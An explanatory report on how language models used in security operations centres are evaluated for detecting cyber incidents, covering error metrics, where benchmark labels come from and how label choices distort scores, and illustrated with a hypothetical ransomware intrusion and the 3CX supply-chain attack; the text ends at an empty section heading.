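# Evaluating language models that detect cyber incidents: ground truth, error costs and human review

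## What the model is asked to decide

Incident detection uses the records computers keep of their activity to determine whether someone has broken into an organisation's systems. For decades, security teams have done this with software that matches the records against known patterns. They now also give the records to large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text. A model may return a single word ("attack" or "harmless"), a recommendation to dismiss a warning, or a full written account of a break-in. How often the answer is right depends a good deal on which of these the team asks for and what it counts as one answer.

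### Logs, alerts and incidents

A log is a list of records that a computer, a program or a network device writes as things happen: a user signs in, a program starts, a firewall lets a connection through. Windows gives each type of record a number, its event ID. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call any observable occurrence of this sort an event in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. An incident, which is much rarer, is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks the law or security policy. One of their examples is ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. "Adverse" events, which have some bad consequence, fall between the two, and Nelson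 and colleagues note that further analysis is often needed to tell whether they amount to an incident.

In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) does that analysis. This is the team that monitors the systems and handles warnings, and its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as collecting logs from across the network, comparing them with a set of rules and a baseline of normal business activity, and raising an alert when something looks unusual. Analysts can also search the SIEM. It covers only the machines that send it logs, so if ten of an organisation's twelve directory servers do, it does not cover the other two.

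An alert indicates only that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. One incident may set off dozens of alerts or none. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), junior "Tier 1" analysts usually make the first decision on each alert (triage), Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for attackers that alerts have missed.

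### One intrusion, from login to encryption

In a hypothetical case, an attacker buys the password of an accountant at a wholesaler. At 22:14 on Monday, the attacker uses it to log on to a server that staff operate from home through Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP). Windows records event 4624, a successful logon. The accountant's own logon produces the same record every morning, except for the time and source address.

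*Cat's Got Your Files* (Friff and Casenove, 2025), published by The DFIR Report, a site that analyses actual break-ins, reconstructs a ransomware intrusion in which the attacker logged on over RDP with valid credentials and left no sign of having guessed them. Writing for the same site, @tas_kmanager, @iiamaleks and UC2 describe a noisier intrusion, in which the attacker spent about four hours trying passwords against many accounts, which fills a log with failed logons.

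At 22:20 the wholesaler's attacker runs a scanner, a program that tries to connect to every machine on the network to find out what is there. The internal firewall records thousands of connections within minutes. Windows records the start of the scanner only if an administrator has turned on that kind of logging. On Tuesday the attacker uses a second stolen password, an administrator's, to connect by RDP to the file server and then to the domain controller, the machine that manages every account in the company. Each connection leaves another event 4624, on a different machine and under the name of a real employee. On Thursday the attacker sends 60 gigabytes of contracts to an outside address for use in blackmail. The firewall logs the address and the volume, but nothing about the contents.

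The conspicuous part of the attack starts on Friday at 23:40, when the attacker installs the ransomware on the servers as a Windows service, a program that runs in the background. Windows records the installation as event 7045. Cybersecurity Help's summary of a list from the Japanese response centre JPCERT/CC gives event 7045 as a trace of the BadRabbit ransomware, and event 7040, a change to a service's settings, as a trace of another family, Midas. On one server the built-in antivirus, Microsoft Defender, recognises the file and writes event 1116 for the detection and event 1117 for the action taken. *Triaging Windows Event Logs for Ransomware Investigations* relies on these two events. On the other servers, where the attacker has switched Defender off, the ransomware deletes the shadow copies (snapshots from which Windows could restore files), clears the event logs, encrypts the files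 and leaves a ransom note. @tas_kmanager and colleagues found the same steps in their case, about 118 hours after the attacker first got in.

By default, Windows does not log each file that a program encrypts, so the logs show little of the damage. Traces of the attacker's earlier steps survive only if the SIEM collected them before the attacker wiped the originals. Even professional investigators are left with gaps. Airbus Protect (2026) traced an intrusion from a VPN login to control of the network but could not establish how the attacker had stolen the credentials, because the logging was too thin.

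Almost every record in this example could also come from routine work. Administrators log on at night, install services, scan their own networks and move large files. The combination of these actions, spread over five days and several machines, distinguishes the attack.

### Three jobs

Hubbard (2026), of the security training organisation SANS, divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding. Language models are now used at every stage. Detection, triage and investigation each end in a verdict, but they differ enough that a good score on one is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

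*Classifying a stretch of log.* The model receives a block of log text, such as half an hour from the remote desktop server, and labels the block or each line "attack" or "harmless", often with a reason and a stated confidence. It cannot look at anything outside the block. If it received the block for Monday from 22:00 to 22:30, it would see one logon and perhaps a program start, but not the thousands of scan records, which are in the firewall's log.

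In alert triage, the input is an alert that another tool has raised. It includes the rule name, the machine, the account, the time, and any context the SOC attaches, such as the machine's importance. The output is a decision to close the alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. An attack that raised no alert never reaches the model.

*Investigating and reporting.* The model starts from an alert and has tools, mainly a search function for the SIEM. It writes a query, the software returns the matching records, and the model uses them to write the next query. Starting from Friday's Defender alert, it might search for logons to that server, find that the administrator's account had connected from the file server, search the file server's records, and find the accountant's session on Monday. When it stops searching, it gives a verdict and writes a report. In this job the model selects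 its own evidence, so its verdict can be wrong because it didn't run a search it needed.

The site flipforensics publishes reports of this last kind. Its *Case 2026-02-18 21:02:13* (2026) concerns a domain controller hit by ransomware. It opens with a summary that rates confidence in the compromise as high and the severity as critical, then gives a timeline with a source and confidence rating for each entry. A different model's report on the same case, flipforensics' *Case 2026-02-18 18:40:01* (2026), has a "Data Gaps" section, which includes a set of registry records with only one timestamp and nothing from the four months before the ransomware was discovered. Readers need that information at least as much as the overall confidence rating to judge how far to trust the conclusion.

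### Rules, anomaly detectors and language models

Older tools also produce verdicts, for example by applying fixed rules. A fixed rule is a condition written by a person, such as one that raises an alert when an address fails to log on twenty times in ten minutes. That rule may catch an attacker who guesses passwords, but it can't catch one who already has the right password. The same input always gives the same output, and an analyst can see why. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) explains that Snort and Suricata, two widely used network monitors, work mainly by such rules, known as signatures.

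An anomaly detector learns from past logs what is normal in one organisation and scores new activity by how far it departs from that. A logon to an accountant's account at 22:14 on a Monday would score high, but so would the accountant's own late logons at the close of the financial year. The detector measures only how unusual the activity is, so someone still has to decide whether it is hostile.

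A language model is trained on a vast body of general text and, without further training, on none of the wholesaler's logs. Its advantage is that it can use material that no rule covers, such as an unfamiliar command or a helpdesk note that an administrator planned to move files on Thursday. It also gives reasons in words. However, its answer can change with the phrasing of the instruction or from one run to the next, and Habibzadeh and colleagues list plausible but false statements among the known faults of language models. The model also has no information about what is normal at the wholesaler unless the SOC provides it.

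The volume of events also limits what the model is asked to decide. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of large SIEM installations that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Rules and detectors pick out a small part of these, and the language model judges only that part.

### The four outcomes

Suppose the wholesaler's SIEM raises 500 alerts between Monday and Friday. That is about the median load in Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), roughly 100 a day. Ten of the 500 come from the attack. A model triages them all, and afterwards someone who knows the truth sorts its decisions:

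| | Model escalates ("attack") | Model closes ("harmless") |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert from the attack** | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| **Harmless alert** | 20 false positives | 470 true negatives |

A false negative is also called a miss. *Precision* is the share of attack verdicts that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 8 / 28, or 29%.

*Recall* is the share of real attack alerts that receive an attack verdict:

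recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 8 / 10, or 80%.

A third figure, the *false-positive rate*, is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless alerts, which is 20 / 490, or 4%. It is based on the same twenty errors as the precision but looks far better because harmless alerts greatly outnumber real ones. Accuracy is even more misleading. The model is right on 478 of 500 alerts, nearly 96%, but a model that closed every alert would be right on 490 and miss the whole attack.

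In a SOC, "false positive" can describe an error by the SIEM or by the language model that reviews its alerts. The Australian guidance uses the term for the SIEM's error, an alert with no incident behind it. When a language model closes that alert, the result is a true negative for the model. A vendor that claims to have "cut false positives" may mean either kind of error.

The table omits alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, for which Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate." It also covers only alerts, so its recall of 80% excludes anything the attacker did without triggering one, such as Monday's logon.

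### What counts as one

Now suppose a different model recognises only the attacker's network scan on Monday. The scan produced 3,500 of the attacker's 4,000 log lines, so recall by log line is 88%. It took 12 of the 300 minutes the attacker was active that week, so recall by minute is 4%. It set off two of the ten alerts, so recall by alert is 20%. Recall by attack case, which counts a whole attack with all its events and alerts once, is 100% because the model recognised part of the only attack.

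All four figures are correct, and precision depends just as much on the unit counted. If the same model mistakes the nightly backup for theft, the error covers 50,000 log lines and 45 minutes but only one alert, so precision is 7% by line, 21% by minute and 67% by alert.

For a defender, the attack case is usually the unit that matters, since one good escalation can start the response. Attacks that did not happen have no natural count, so scoring by case gives no true negatives or false-positive rate. Scoring by case also needs a deadline for detection. Without one, a model that escalates the scan on Monday night, leaving the wholesaler four days to act, gets the same score of one out of one as a model that escalates only the ransom note on Friday.

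### Use and authority in late 2026

Most figures on adoption come from vendor-sponsored surveys and vary with the wording of the question. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), sponsored by the security vendor Dataminr (2026), reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. "Machine learning" includes the older anomaly detectors. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), sponsored by Backslash Security, covers uses closer to the three jobs, with 56% of respondents using generative AI to analyse logs and 40% using it to write incident reports. However, all 536 respondents came from organisations that already used AI or planned to.

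In a survey of 250 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, 40% used AI in daily SOC work and 56% were evaluating or piloting it (Davison, 2026, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*). Dropzone AI, another seller, found that 39% used AI for autonomous investigations (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint asked about "agentic" AI, meaning models that act through tools, and found that 25% used it actively and 20% were running pilots (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). It seems fair to say that roughly a quarter to two fifths of teams use such systems regularly, though none of these samples was drawn to represent the whole field.

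Security teams use AI more widely than they let it make decisions alone. Among Bromiley's respondents who use AI, 7% call their deployment fully autonomous, and the largest group, 33%, describe it as deployed but not essential. When asked where they would be confident in an AI decision without human involvement, 37% of respondents chose alert triage and 30% chose confirming a real threat. Flashpoint's respondents let agents rank alerts and block network addresses, but many are wary of going further, and one told the company that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." In most SOCs, then, a person is still responsible for the verdict, though people tend to accept what a machine has already concluded (automation bias).

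Few teams could say how often their own system is wrong. In Bromiley's survey, 45% measure the time and cost that AI saves, while 25% track recall and 17% track the false-positive rate. Recall is harder to measure than time saved because someone has to know which of the closed alerts were attacks.

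## Where the correct labels come from

Scoring a model's verdicts requires ground truth, meaning a correct label of "attack" or "harmless" for every alert or stretch of log in the test. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat, but a log record alone rarely shows which label is correct. Windows records the same logon event, 4624, for the wholesaler's accountant and for the attacker, so the label has to come from somebody who knows which of them logged on.

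Depending on the test, the correct labels come from a researcher who staged the attack, a hired attacker with a timetable, whoever wrote the training exercise, or an analyst on shift. These people make different mistakes, and their mistakes affect the score because a model that answers correctly where the label is wrong is marked wrong.

### Attacks scripted in a laboratory

The surest way to know that a log contains an attack is to carry out the attack yourself. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) recorded their own activity to create 25 of the 51 scenarios in AuditBench, their test of how well language models investigate logs. They set up virtual machines running Windows or Linux, switched on detailed logging and worked through a written list of steps, noting the time of each. Nobody did anything else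 on the machines during a recording. Twenty of these scenarios contain attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The other five contain only ordinary work such as installing software, managing files and browsing the web.

Labels made this way are about as reliable as labels get, but the test covers only some kinds of attack. For the task of telling attacks from false alarms, Anand and colleagues picked techniques that clearly indicated a compromise, because they needed a yes-or-no label that a program could score. Some scenarios also include extra steps to remove any doubt, such as deleting the keys after encrypting files. These choices make sense for labelling, but they exclude cases like the wholesaler's Monday evening logon, which was valid and looks suspicious only in light of the next four days. The recordings also last only between one and 36 minutes,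 too short to include a slow attack.

A correct label can also be too coarse. AuditBench's alert-triage task has one label for each scenario, but the model receives the log in blocks of up to 400 lines. The largest attack scenario has 5,198 lines in condensed form, split into 13 blocks. The model earns its point if it flags any of the 13, even one in which nothing hostile happened. In the harmless scenarios, however, every flagged block counts as a separate false positive.

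### Alerts matched to a list of attack steps

The AIT Log Data Set, from the Austrian Institute of Technology, uses scripting on a larger scale. It simulates eight small companies with mail servers, file shares, websites and firewalls. Software imitates the staff around the clock, and the researchers inject attack steps at known times and label the resulting log lines. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) uses 2,655,821 alerts that four detection tools produced from these logs.

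Nobody can label that many alerts by hand, so a program does it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes the procedure used for its own triage test, ALERT-BENCH. The program compares each alert with the annotated log events. It uses a separate comparison based on connections for alerts from the network monitor Suricata, and another for alerts that span several records. The program labels an alert "attack" if it matches an annotated attack event, and benign otherwise.

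An alert that matches no attack step may still come from an attack. The matching can fail, for instance when a tool raises its alert some time after the events that caused it. An attack can also have side effects that nobody annotated. For example, a scan may slow a server down until a monitoring program raises an alert, which matches no attack step. These gaps are probably small in a closed simulation, where the only attackers are the scripted ones. Treating unmatched alerts as harmless would be much riskier on a live network, because the list of known attacks there is never complete.

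A few wrong matches can remove an entire attack step from a test. ALERT-BENCH's sample holds 1,247 alerts from one simulated company, 225 of them labelled as attacks. Of these, 126 come from a search for hidden web directories, 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, three from a scan for network services and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Mislabelling those last two alerts would remove the only step in which the attacker takes control of anything.

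Two detection rules, both triggered when a web server rejects malformed requests, account for 220 of the attack alerts in the sample and none of the benign ones. A one-line filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would reach 98% recall with no false positives, without examining any evidence. Judging by the totals, it would miss only the service scan and the two administrator alerts. Of the 1,022 benign alerts, 433 report a successful login to a mail server. All 433 are labelled harmless, presumably correctly, so a model could close every successful login without being marked wrong, although doing so would be a serious mistake in the wholesaler's case.

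Even a perfect match shows only that an alert is part of an attack, not whether it is worth escalating, which is what a SOC wants to know. Suppose an analyst escalates one of the 220 web alerts and closes the rest as more of the same. The response team has all it needs, yet recall by alert is 1 in 225, or 0.4%. Another analyst might close all 220 because strangers probe every public web server all day and this probe found nothing. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the attacker did next, which the label doesn't include.

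Researchers who build on the AIT labels sometimes extend them to cover more than the labelled entries. Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models*, grouped more than 19 million log entries into about 44,000 sessions, averaging over 400 entries each, to train a model to read logs. In the companion set for training it to detect attacks, a session counts as an attack if any entry in it is labelled as one. The example answers used in the first stage of training (a summary, the anomalies, a risk rating and a recommendation) came from expert rules and older detectors. A language model trained on such answers learns to reproduce the older tools' verdicts, including the wrong ones.

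### An exercise with a timetable

A red team attacks an organisation at its request and records what it does. Its attacks are less tidy than scripted ones and take place amid far more ordinary activity. The largest public set of system logs, OpTC, comes from such an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which published a timeline of the attacks along with the logs. Anand and colleagues took the other 26 AuditBench scenarios from OpTC.

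The researchers first tried to look up each attack at its documented time, but the timeline was often off by seconds. In one of the OpTC scenarios, the machine wrote 2,041 condensed log lines in 20 seconds, so an error of five seconds would put the label about 500 lines away from the attack. Three researchers therefore went through the timeline by hand and noted up to eight identifying details for each step, such as the process name, the user and the network address. They then searched the logs for matching lines and extracted a window around them, usually ten seconds on either side. Two researchers graphed the interactions between programs, files and machines in each window and checked the graph for further attack steps. One 20-second window contained nine instances of the attacker moving to another machine.

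All this work supports the "attack" labels, but the "harmless" labels rest on the absence of documentation. For five of the ten benign OpTC scenarios, Anand and colleagues took a random minute from machines that don't appear in the timeline. If the red team touched one of those machines and failed to write it down, the label is wrong. The labels for the other five are more reliable. Anand and colleagues ran a recent anomaly detector, Velox, on logs from before the first day of the attack and kept five of the alerts it raised. The red team can't have caused these alerts unless the start date is wrong. These five scenarios are also the more useful test, because their activity has already triggered false alarms in another detector.

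Other public data needed similar corrections. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) generated alerts from DEDALE, a set of Windows logs published in 2025 to test how well systems detect advanced attackers. The researchers had to review the labels and correct some of them before they trusted the result.

### Cases with published solutions

Websites that train junior analysts are a ready source of labelled cases. A trainee downloads the evidence from an intrusion, such as a recording of network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and answers questions about it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used 25 such cases, with 229 questions, to build the investigation part of their test, SIABench. They took the answers from official solutions and public write-ups, then checked them against the evidence.

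Language models learn from public text, so a model may have seen the write-up of a case during training. It can then answer correctly from memory, and its score will overstate how well it investigates. Researchers call this contamination. Jajodia and colleagues had another language model reword each case description, replaced the names of companies and people with phrases like "an employee", and gave the files neutral names. They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. From "What are the attacker's two IP addresses?", a model could learn that there was an attacker and how many addresses to look for, so they asked instead whether any addresses recently in contact with the server seemed suspicious. They dropped questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

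Rewording a case makes it harder for a model to recognise, but the evidence can still identify it. A traffic recording contains the attacker's actual address even if the file is renamed, and a model that has memorised the write-up may have memorised that address too. A stronger safeguard, which Jajodia and colleagues also used, is to test models on cases published after their training data ended. Each new generation of models needs new cases, because its training data may include the old ones. The same limit applies to AuditBench, whose labels and documentation are now public, and to the AIT labels. ALERT-BENCH hides the labels while a model investigates, but this does not help if the labels were in the model's training data.

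A second weakness of published cases as ground truth is that nearly all of them are attacks. All 25 of SIABench's investigations involve attacks, so a model is not penalized for assuming an attack from the start. Jajodia and colleagues cover false alarms in a separate set of 135 alert-triage scenarios, which also includes real attacks.

### Faults that stay in circulation

Sometimes the test data contains the correct label. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) set out to reproduce the results of AIRTAG, an earlier detector that processes logs as text, on a public data set named ATLAS. The code released with AIRTAG used logs already prepared by ATLAS's own process, which merges three types of log into one table. The text still contained a marker that corresponded to the correct label. A model that relied on this marker would have scored well without learning anything about attacks, so the researchers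 removed it before training and testing.

The best-documented faults are in CIC-IDS2017, a set of network traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in July 2017. The traffic imitates 25 users and includes 14 types of attack. Most researchers use "flows" instead of the raw traffic. These are summaries of each connection, with about 80 measurements each, calculated by a program called CICFlowMeter. Each flow is labeled according to its start time and addresses, so when the program splits a connection into several flows or records the wrong time, a flow may get the wrong label.

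It did so often enough that other researchers spent years on corrections. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists duplicated packets, wrongly built flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors among the faults that users reported. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) adds miscalculated measurements and wrongly identified network protocols. Engelen and colleagues traced systematic errors in the flows and labels and released a corrected version. Lanvin and colleagues found that such errors substantially change detectors' reported performance.

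The attacks were also too easy to detect. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that a decision tree, one of the simplest learning methods, separates the malicious flows perfectly, perhaps partly because pieces of the same connection appear in both the training and the test data. Scores are hard to compare across papers. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers merge some attack types, leave others out and downsample the data in different ways, so in practice they test on different datasets with the same name.

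Despite these findings, the set is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which recounts the audits by Engelen and Lanvin, describes it as one of the most used benchmarks for network intrusion detection. The paper's experiments start from the corrected release, but the researchers still had to remove exact duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. Those experiments test conventional detectors, while recent tests of language models rely more on other material. AuditBench uses its own recordings and OpTC, ALERT-BENCH uses the AIT data, and SIABench bases its investigations on training cases. These sources have been public for less time, and nobody has yet audited them as thoroughly.

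### The verdicts of working analysts

A SOC produces labels every day, since analysts give a verdict on each alert they close or escalate. Unlike simulations, these labels cover real attacks and real false alarms in their natural proportions. For *Carbon Filter* (2024), a triage tool that groups similar alerts, researchers collected 7,193 alerts over three months from the team that writes a security product's detection rules. The analysts marked 74 of them, about 1%, as malicious. A second team, which triages alerts for customers, supplied 2,822 alerts from one month and marked 88 as malicious.

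Analysts disagree, and several of them reviewed each alert in the first set. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when attacks are rare. Two analysts who each marked 1% of alerts as malicious at random would agree on about 98% of them (0.99² + 0.01²), but their expected kappa would be zero because kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

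The researchers then removed every alert on which the analysts disagreed. The remaining alerts have cleaner labels, but they make the test easier than the job because they exclude the cases that divide experts, where a second opinion from a machine would be most useful. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct, since analysts who trained together and read the same threat reports can all overlook the same thing.

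### The misses nobody records

Operational labels have a deeper problem, which is that a SOC checks escalated alerts much more thoroughly than closed ones. An escalated alert goes to a more senior analyst, who finds out whether it was an attack. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review. SOCs have little incentive to review closed alerts, since they close them to stop spending time on them. The records therefore contain nearly all of the false positives and few of the false negatives. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It also occurs in a study of a screening test if only the patients who test positive have a biopsy.

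To illustrate the size of the effect, we can scale the wholesaler's week of 500 alerts up to 10,000 in the same proportions. That gives 200 attack alerts, of which the model escalates 160 and closes 40. Suppose four of those 40 are later discovered to be attacks, for example because a bank or a customer calls.

| What happens to the alert | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The model escalates it and an analyst investigates | 160 | 400 |
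| The model closes it and the truth comes out later | 4 | 0 |
| The model closes it and nobody looks again | 36 | 9,400 |

The SOC knows of 164 attack alerts, and the model caught 160 of them, so recall according to the records is 160 / 164, or 98%. The model actually missed 40 of 200 attack alerts, but the records include only four of those misses. True recall is 160 / 200, or 80%.

The bias also works against any better model. Suppose a new model escalates all 200 attack alerts and the same 400 harmless ones. Its true precision is 200 / 600, or 33%, up from 29% for the old model. But if the SOC scores it against past records, the 36 attacks that nobody noticed are labeled "harmless" and count as false positives. Its measured precision is then 164 / 600, or 27%, and it appears to raise more false alarms than the old model.

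The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the closed alerts as carefully as the escalated ones. If the SOC re-examines a tenth of them, 944 alerts, it should find about four attacks, which implies about 40 among all the closed alerts and a recall of 80%. This estimate is rough, because with four found, the 95% range runs from about 11 to about 102 missed attacks, which puts recall between 94% and 61%. A sample of 94 would be nearly useless, since two times out of three it would contain no attack alerts. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every attack in the sample and that the logs they need still exist.

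### 3CX: correct alerts with the wrong label

An analyst can also investigate a correct alert and still label it wrongly. This happened in many organisations at once in March 2023. 3CX makes office telephone software and says it has more than 600,000 business customers. Attackers had broken into the company and tampered with its desktop program, which 3CX then sent to customers as a regular, digitally signed update.

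SentinelOne (2023), a security software company, saw a jump in detections of the 3CX program from 22 March. Its software blocked and quarantined the tampered installers. Customers asked about this on 3CX's forum. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the moderators seemed to regard the detections as SentinelOne's error and sent customers to SentinelOne for help.

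3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company had checked the file with VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus programs on an upload, and that none of them had flagged it. SecurityWeek's *Mandiant Investigating 3CX Hack as Evidence Shows Attackers Had Access for Months* reports that Galea said telephone software sets off false alarms "quite frequently" and admitted that 3CX should have acted sooner. 3CX's doubt about the alert was understandable, since most earlier alerts of this kind had presumably been false and a second test had come back clean. But the clean result was weak evidence against the alert, because the antivirus programs examined a file, while SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the program did when it ran.

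On 29 March the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity in the program, and the next day 3CX confirmed the problem and apologised. Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that 3CX hired to investigate, later found that the attackers had reached the machines on which 3CX builds its Windows and Mac programs, according to 3CX's report *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*. The intrusion had begun in 2022, when an employee installed different tampered software on a home computer. The alerts of 22 March had therefore been correct, but for about a week many SOCs' records listed them as false positives.

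Even the people who build a detector can need time to be sure what it has found. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a promotional account, describes an angry customer whose call centre had stopped working because Palo Alto's product was blocking the 3CX program. The company's researchers took almost a day to work out why, and some customers overrode the block in the meantime.

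The case also shows how much a label depends on its definition. When Fortinet tested the tampered installer, its product first raised an alert about the program opening a network port. The untampered version does that too, and Fortinet classes the alert as a false positive for both. A procedure that labels alerts by matching them to attack events might well call it a true positive, because the installation was backdoored. 3CX stressed that the malicious files had lain dormant on the vast majority of machines. Someone who labels by harm done would mark alerts on those machines "harmless", but they could count as incidents under NIST's definition, which includes imminent harm.

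Many customers acted on the wrong label. Fortinet reports that organisations which mistook the alerts for false positives set exceptions, which told their security software to ignore the program in future. The tampered program waited seven days after installation before fetching its final stage. If an exception was broad enough, this more dangerous step could then go ahead without raising an alert for an analyst or a model to label.

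## Labelling ransomware, and one test taken apart

Victims of ransomware usually find locked files and a ransom note, which show that an attack took place. They don't show when it began, which log records belong to it, or how to label a machine on which the ransomware started and then failed. Anyone who builds a test has to decide these points to establish ground truth before scoring a model, and two careful researchers can decide them differently.

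### When the attack begins

At the wholesaler, the attacker logged on at 22:14 on Monday and installed the ransomware at 23:40 on Friday, a little over 97 hours later. A labeller could date the start of the attack to the logon, the network scan six minutes later, the theft of the contracts on Thursday or the first encrypted file. If the labeller chooses encryption, they mark everything before Friday night as "harmless", and a model's decision to escalate the scan on Monday counts as a false positive, even though it was the most useful verdict of the week.

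Dating the attack from the logon causes the opposite problem. *LMDG* (2025), which describes a set of logs of attackers moving between machines, uses the term "injection timing" for labelling everything in the attack period as malicious. The wholesaler's attacker was active for about five of the 97 hours, so most records labelled "attack" would come from ordinary staff activity and the nightly backups. LMDG's own, narrower procedure takes a list of the affected machines and the malicious processes (running programs) on each, and extracts the records that belong to each attack step. Labelling by process alone would still miss Monday's logon, which Windows itself recorded and which involved no malicious program.

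Real intrusions have a similar gap between entry and damage. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 intrusions of all kinds that the security company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The median attack was detected three days after it began. Attackers typically tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows system that manages an organisation's accounts, after only 3.4 hours. They took data about 79 hours in, less than two hours before anyone noticed them. A label that starts at encryption therefore leaves out most of the time a defender had to act.

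The first intruder may not be the one who encrypts the files. According to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began from an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. Typically, one group breaks in and passes the access to another. The median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a second intrusion to come. If a labeller records the first group's malware as minor and unrelated to the ransomware, a test built on those labels penalises a model for treating it as a warning.

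Researchers who script an attack can set the time of each step in advance. In *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026), each attack session follows a 20-minute plan, with entry at the start, a remote-access program after two minutes, the theft of saved passwords after six and a way of keeping access after eight. Those times would allow a separate label for each step, although the researchers also label the whole session "attack". The drawback is that a detector trained on such regular sessions might learn the timetable along with the attack.

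### Run, blocked, failed or encrypted

For *Triaging Windows Event Logs for Ransomware Investigations*, Perumal P S tried to run 37 ransomware variants on Windows 11 in 2022 with Microsoft Defender switched on. Defender detected 28. Of the other nine, four were incompatible with the system, one crashed, one had a memory problem and three encrypted files. The test therefore included 37 attempts to run ransomware, but only three undetected attacks that encrypted files.

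Defender's recall depends on how attacks are labelled. If every attempt to run ransomware counts as an attack, its recall is 28 of 37, or 76%. If only attempts that encrypted files count, and Defender stopped the 28 variants it detected before they did damage, its recall is zero of three. (Both figures are this report's own calculations.) The second result is absurd, but any label based on the outcome produces it, because a successful defence prevents the damage that the label relies on. Leaving out the six variants that failed on their own would raise recall to 28 of 31, or 90%, but that isn't quite fair either, since some of the 28 might also have failed if Defender had let them run.

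Attacks on actual organisations show the same split. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year about how it ended. In 40% of cases the attackers encrypted data, and in another 16% they both encrypted and stole it. Defenders stopped 41% of the attacks before encryption, and 2% were extortion without encryption. These figures rely on IT managers' recollections, but if they are roughly right, a data set that labels only encrypted machines as ransomware leaves out more than two fifths of the attacks.

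In a laboratory, a file that antivirus companies call ransomware may do nothing when someone runs it. For *DEFEAT*, Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 28,034 supposed ransomware files and used 292, about 1%. Many of the rest were near-copies that behaved identically, but others never attacked. The researchers ran 30 of the excluded files for ten minutes each on a virtual machine. None encrypted anything or left a ransom note, and the researchers concluded that individual antivirus vendors had mislabelled them. The files they kept had to both leave a ransom note and encrypt files, which makes their labels about as reliable as possible.

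Their conclusion about the excluded files is less firm. *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025) points out that current ransomware often recognises an artificial environment and stays inactive. That study therefore used a machine built to resemble an ordinary office computer, with full internet access and more than 1,000 documents, pictures and videos. A file that does nothing for ten minutes in a bare virtual machine may be harmless, may have detected the virtual machine, or may be set to act later. Even if none of the 30 files tested was working ransomware, as many as 10% of the excluded files could be (own calculation, one-sided 95% bound).

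Failed runs also change which ransomware a test contains. In *MLRan* (2025), a survey and data set of ransomware behaviour, one collection starts with 549 samples from 103 families, which are groups of variants that share code. An automated analysis system successfully processed 426 of the samples (78%), but these came from only 34 of the families (33%). A detector's score on those samples therefore gives little indication of how well it detects the other 69 families.

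Files can also be encrypted on a machine where no ransomware ever ran. Sophos' *WantToCry ransomware remotely encrypts files* describes attacks in which the attackers guessed passwords for Windows file sharing, copied the files to their own servers, encrypted them there and wrote them back. A label for "malicious program on this machine" would be "no" even for a server whose files had all been encrypted this way. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that attackers used remote encryption in about 60% of human-operated ransomware attacks, usually by encrypting one machine's files from another.

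### Records that no longer exist

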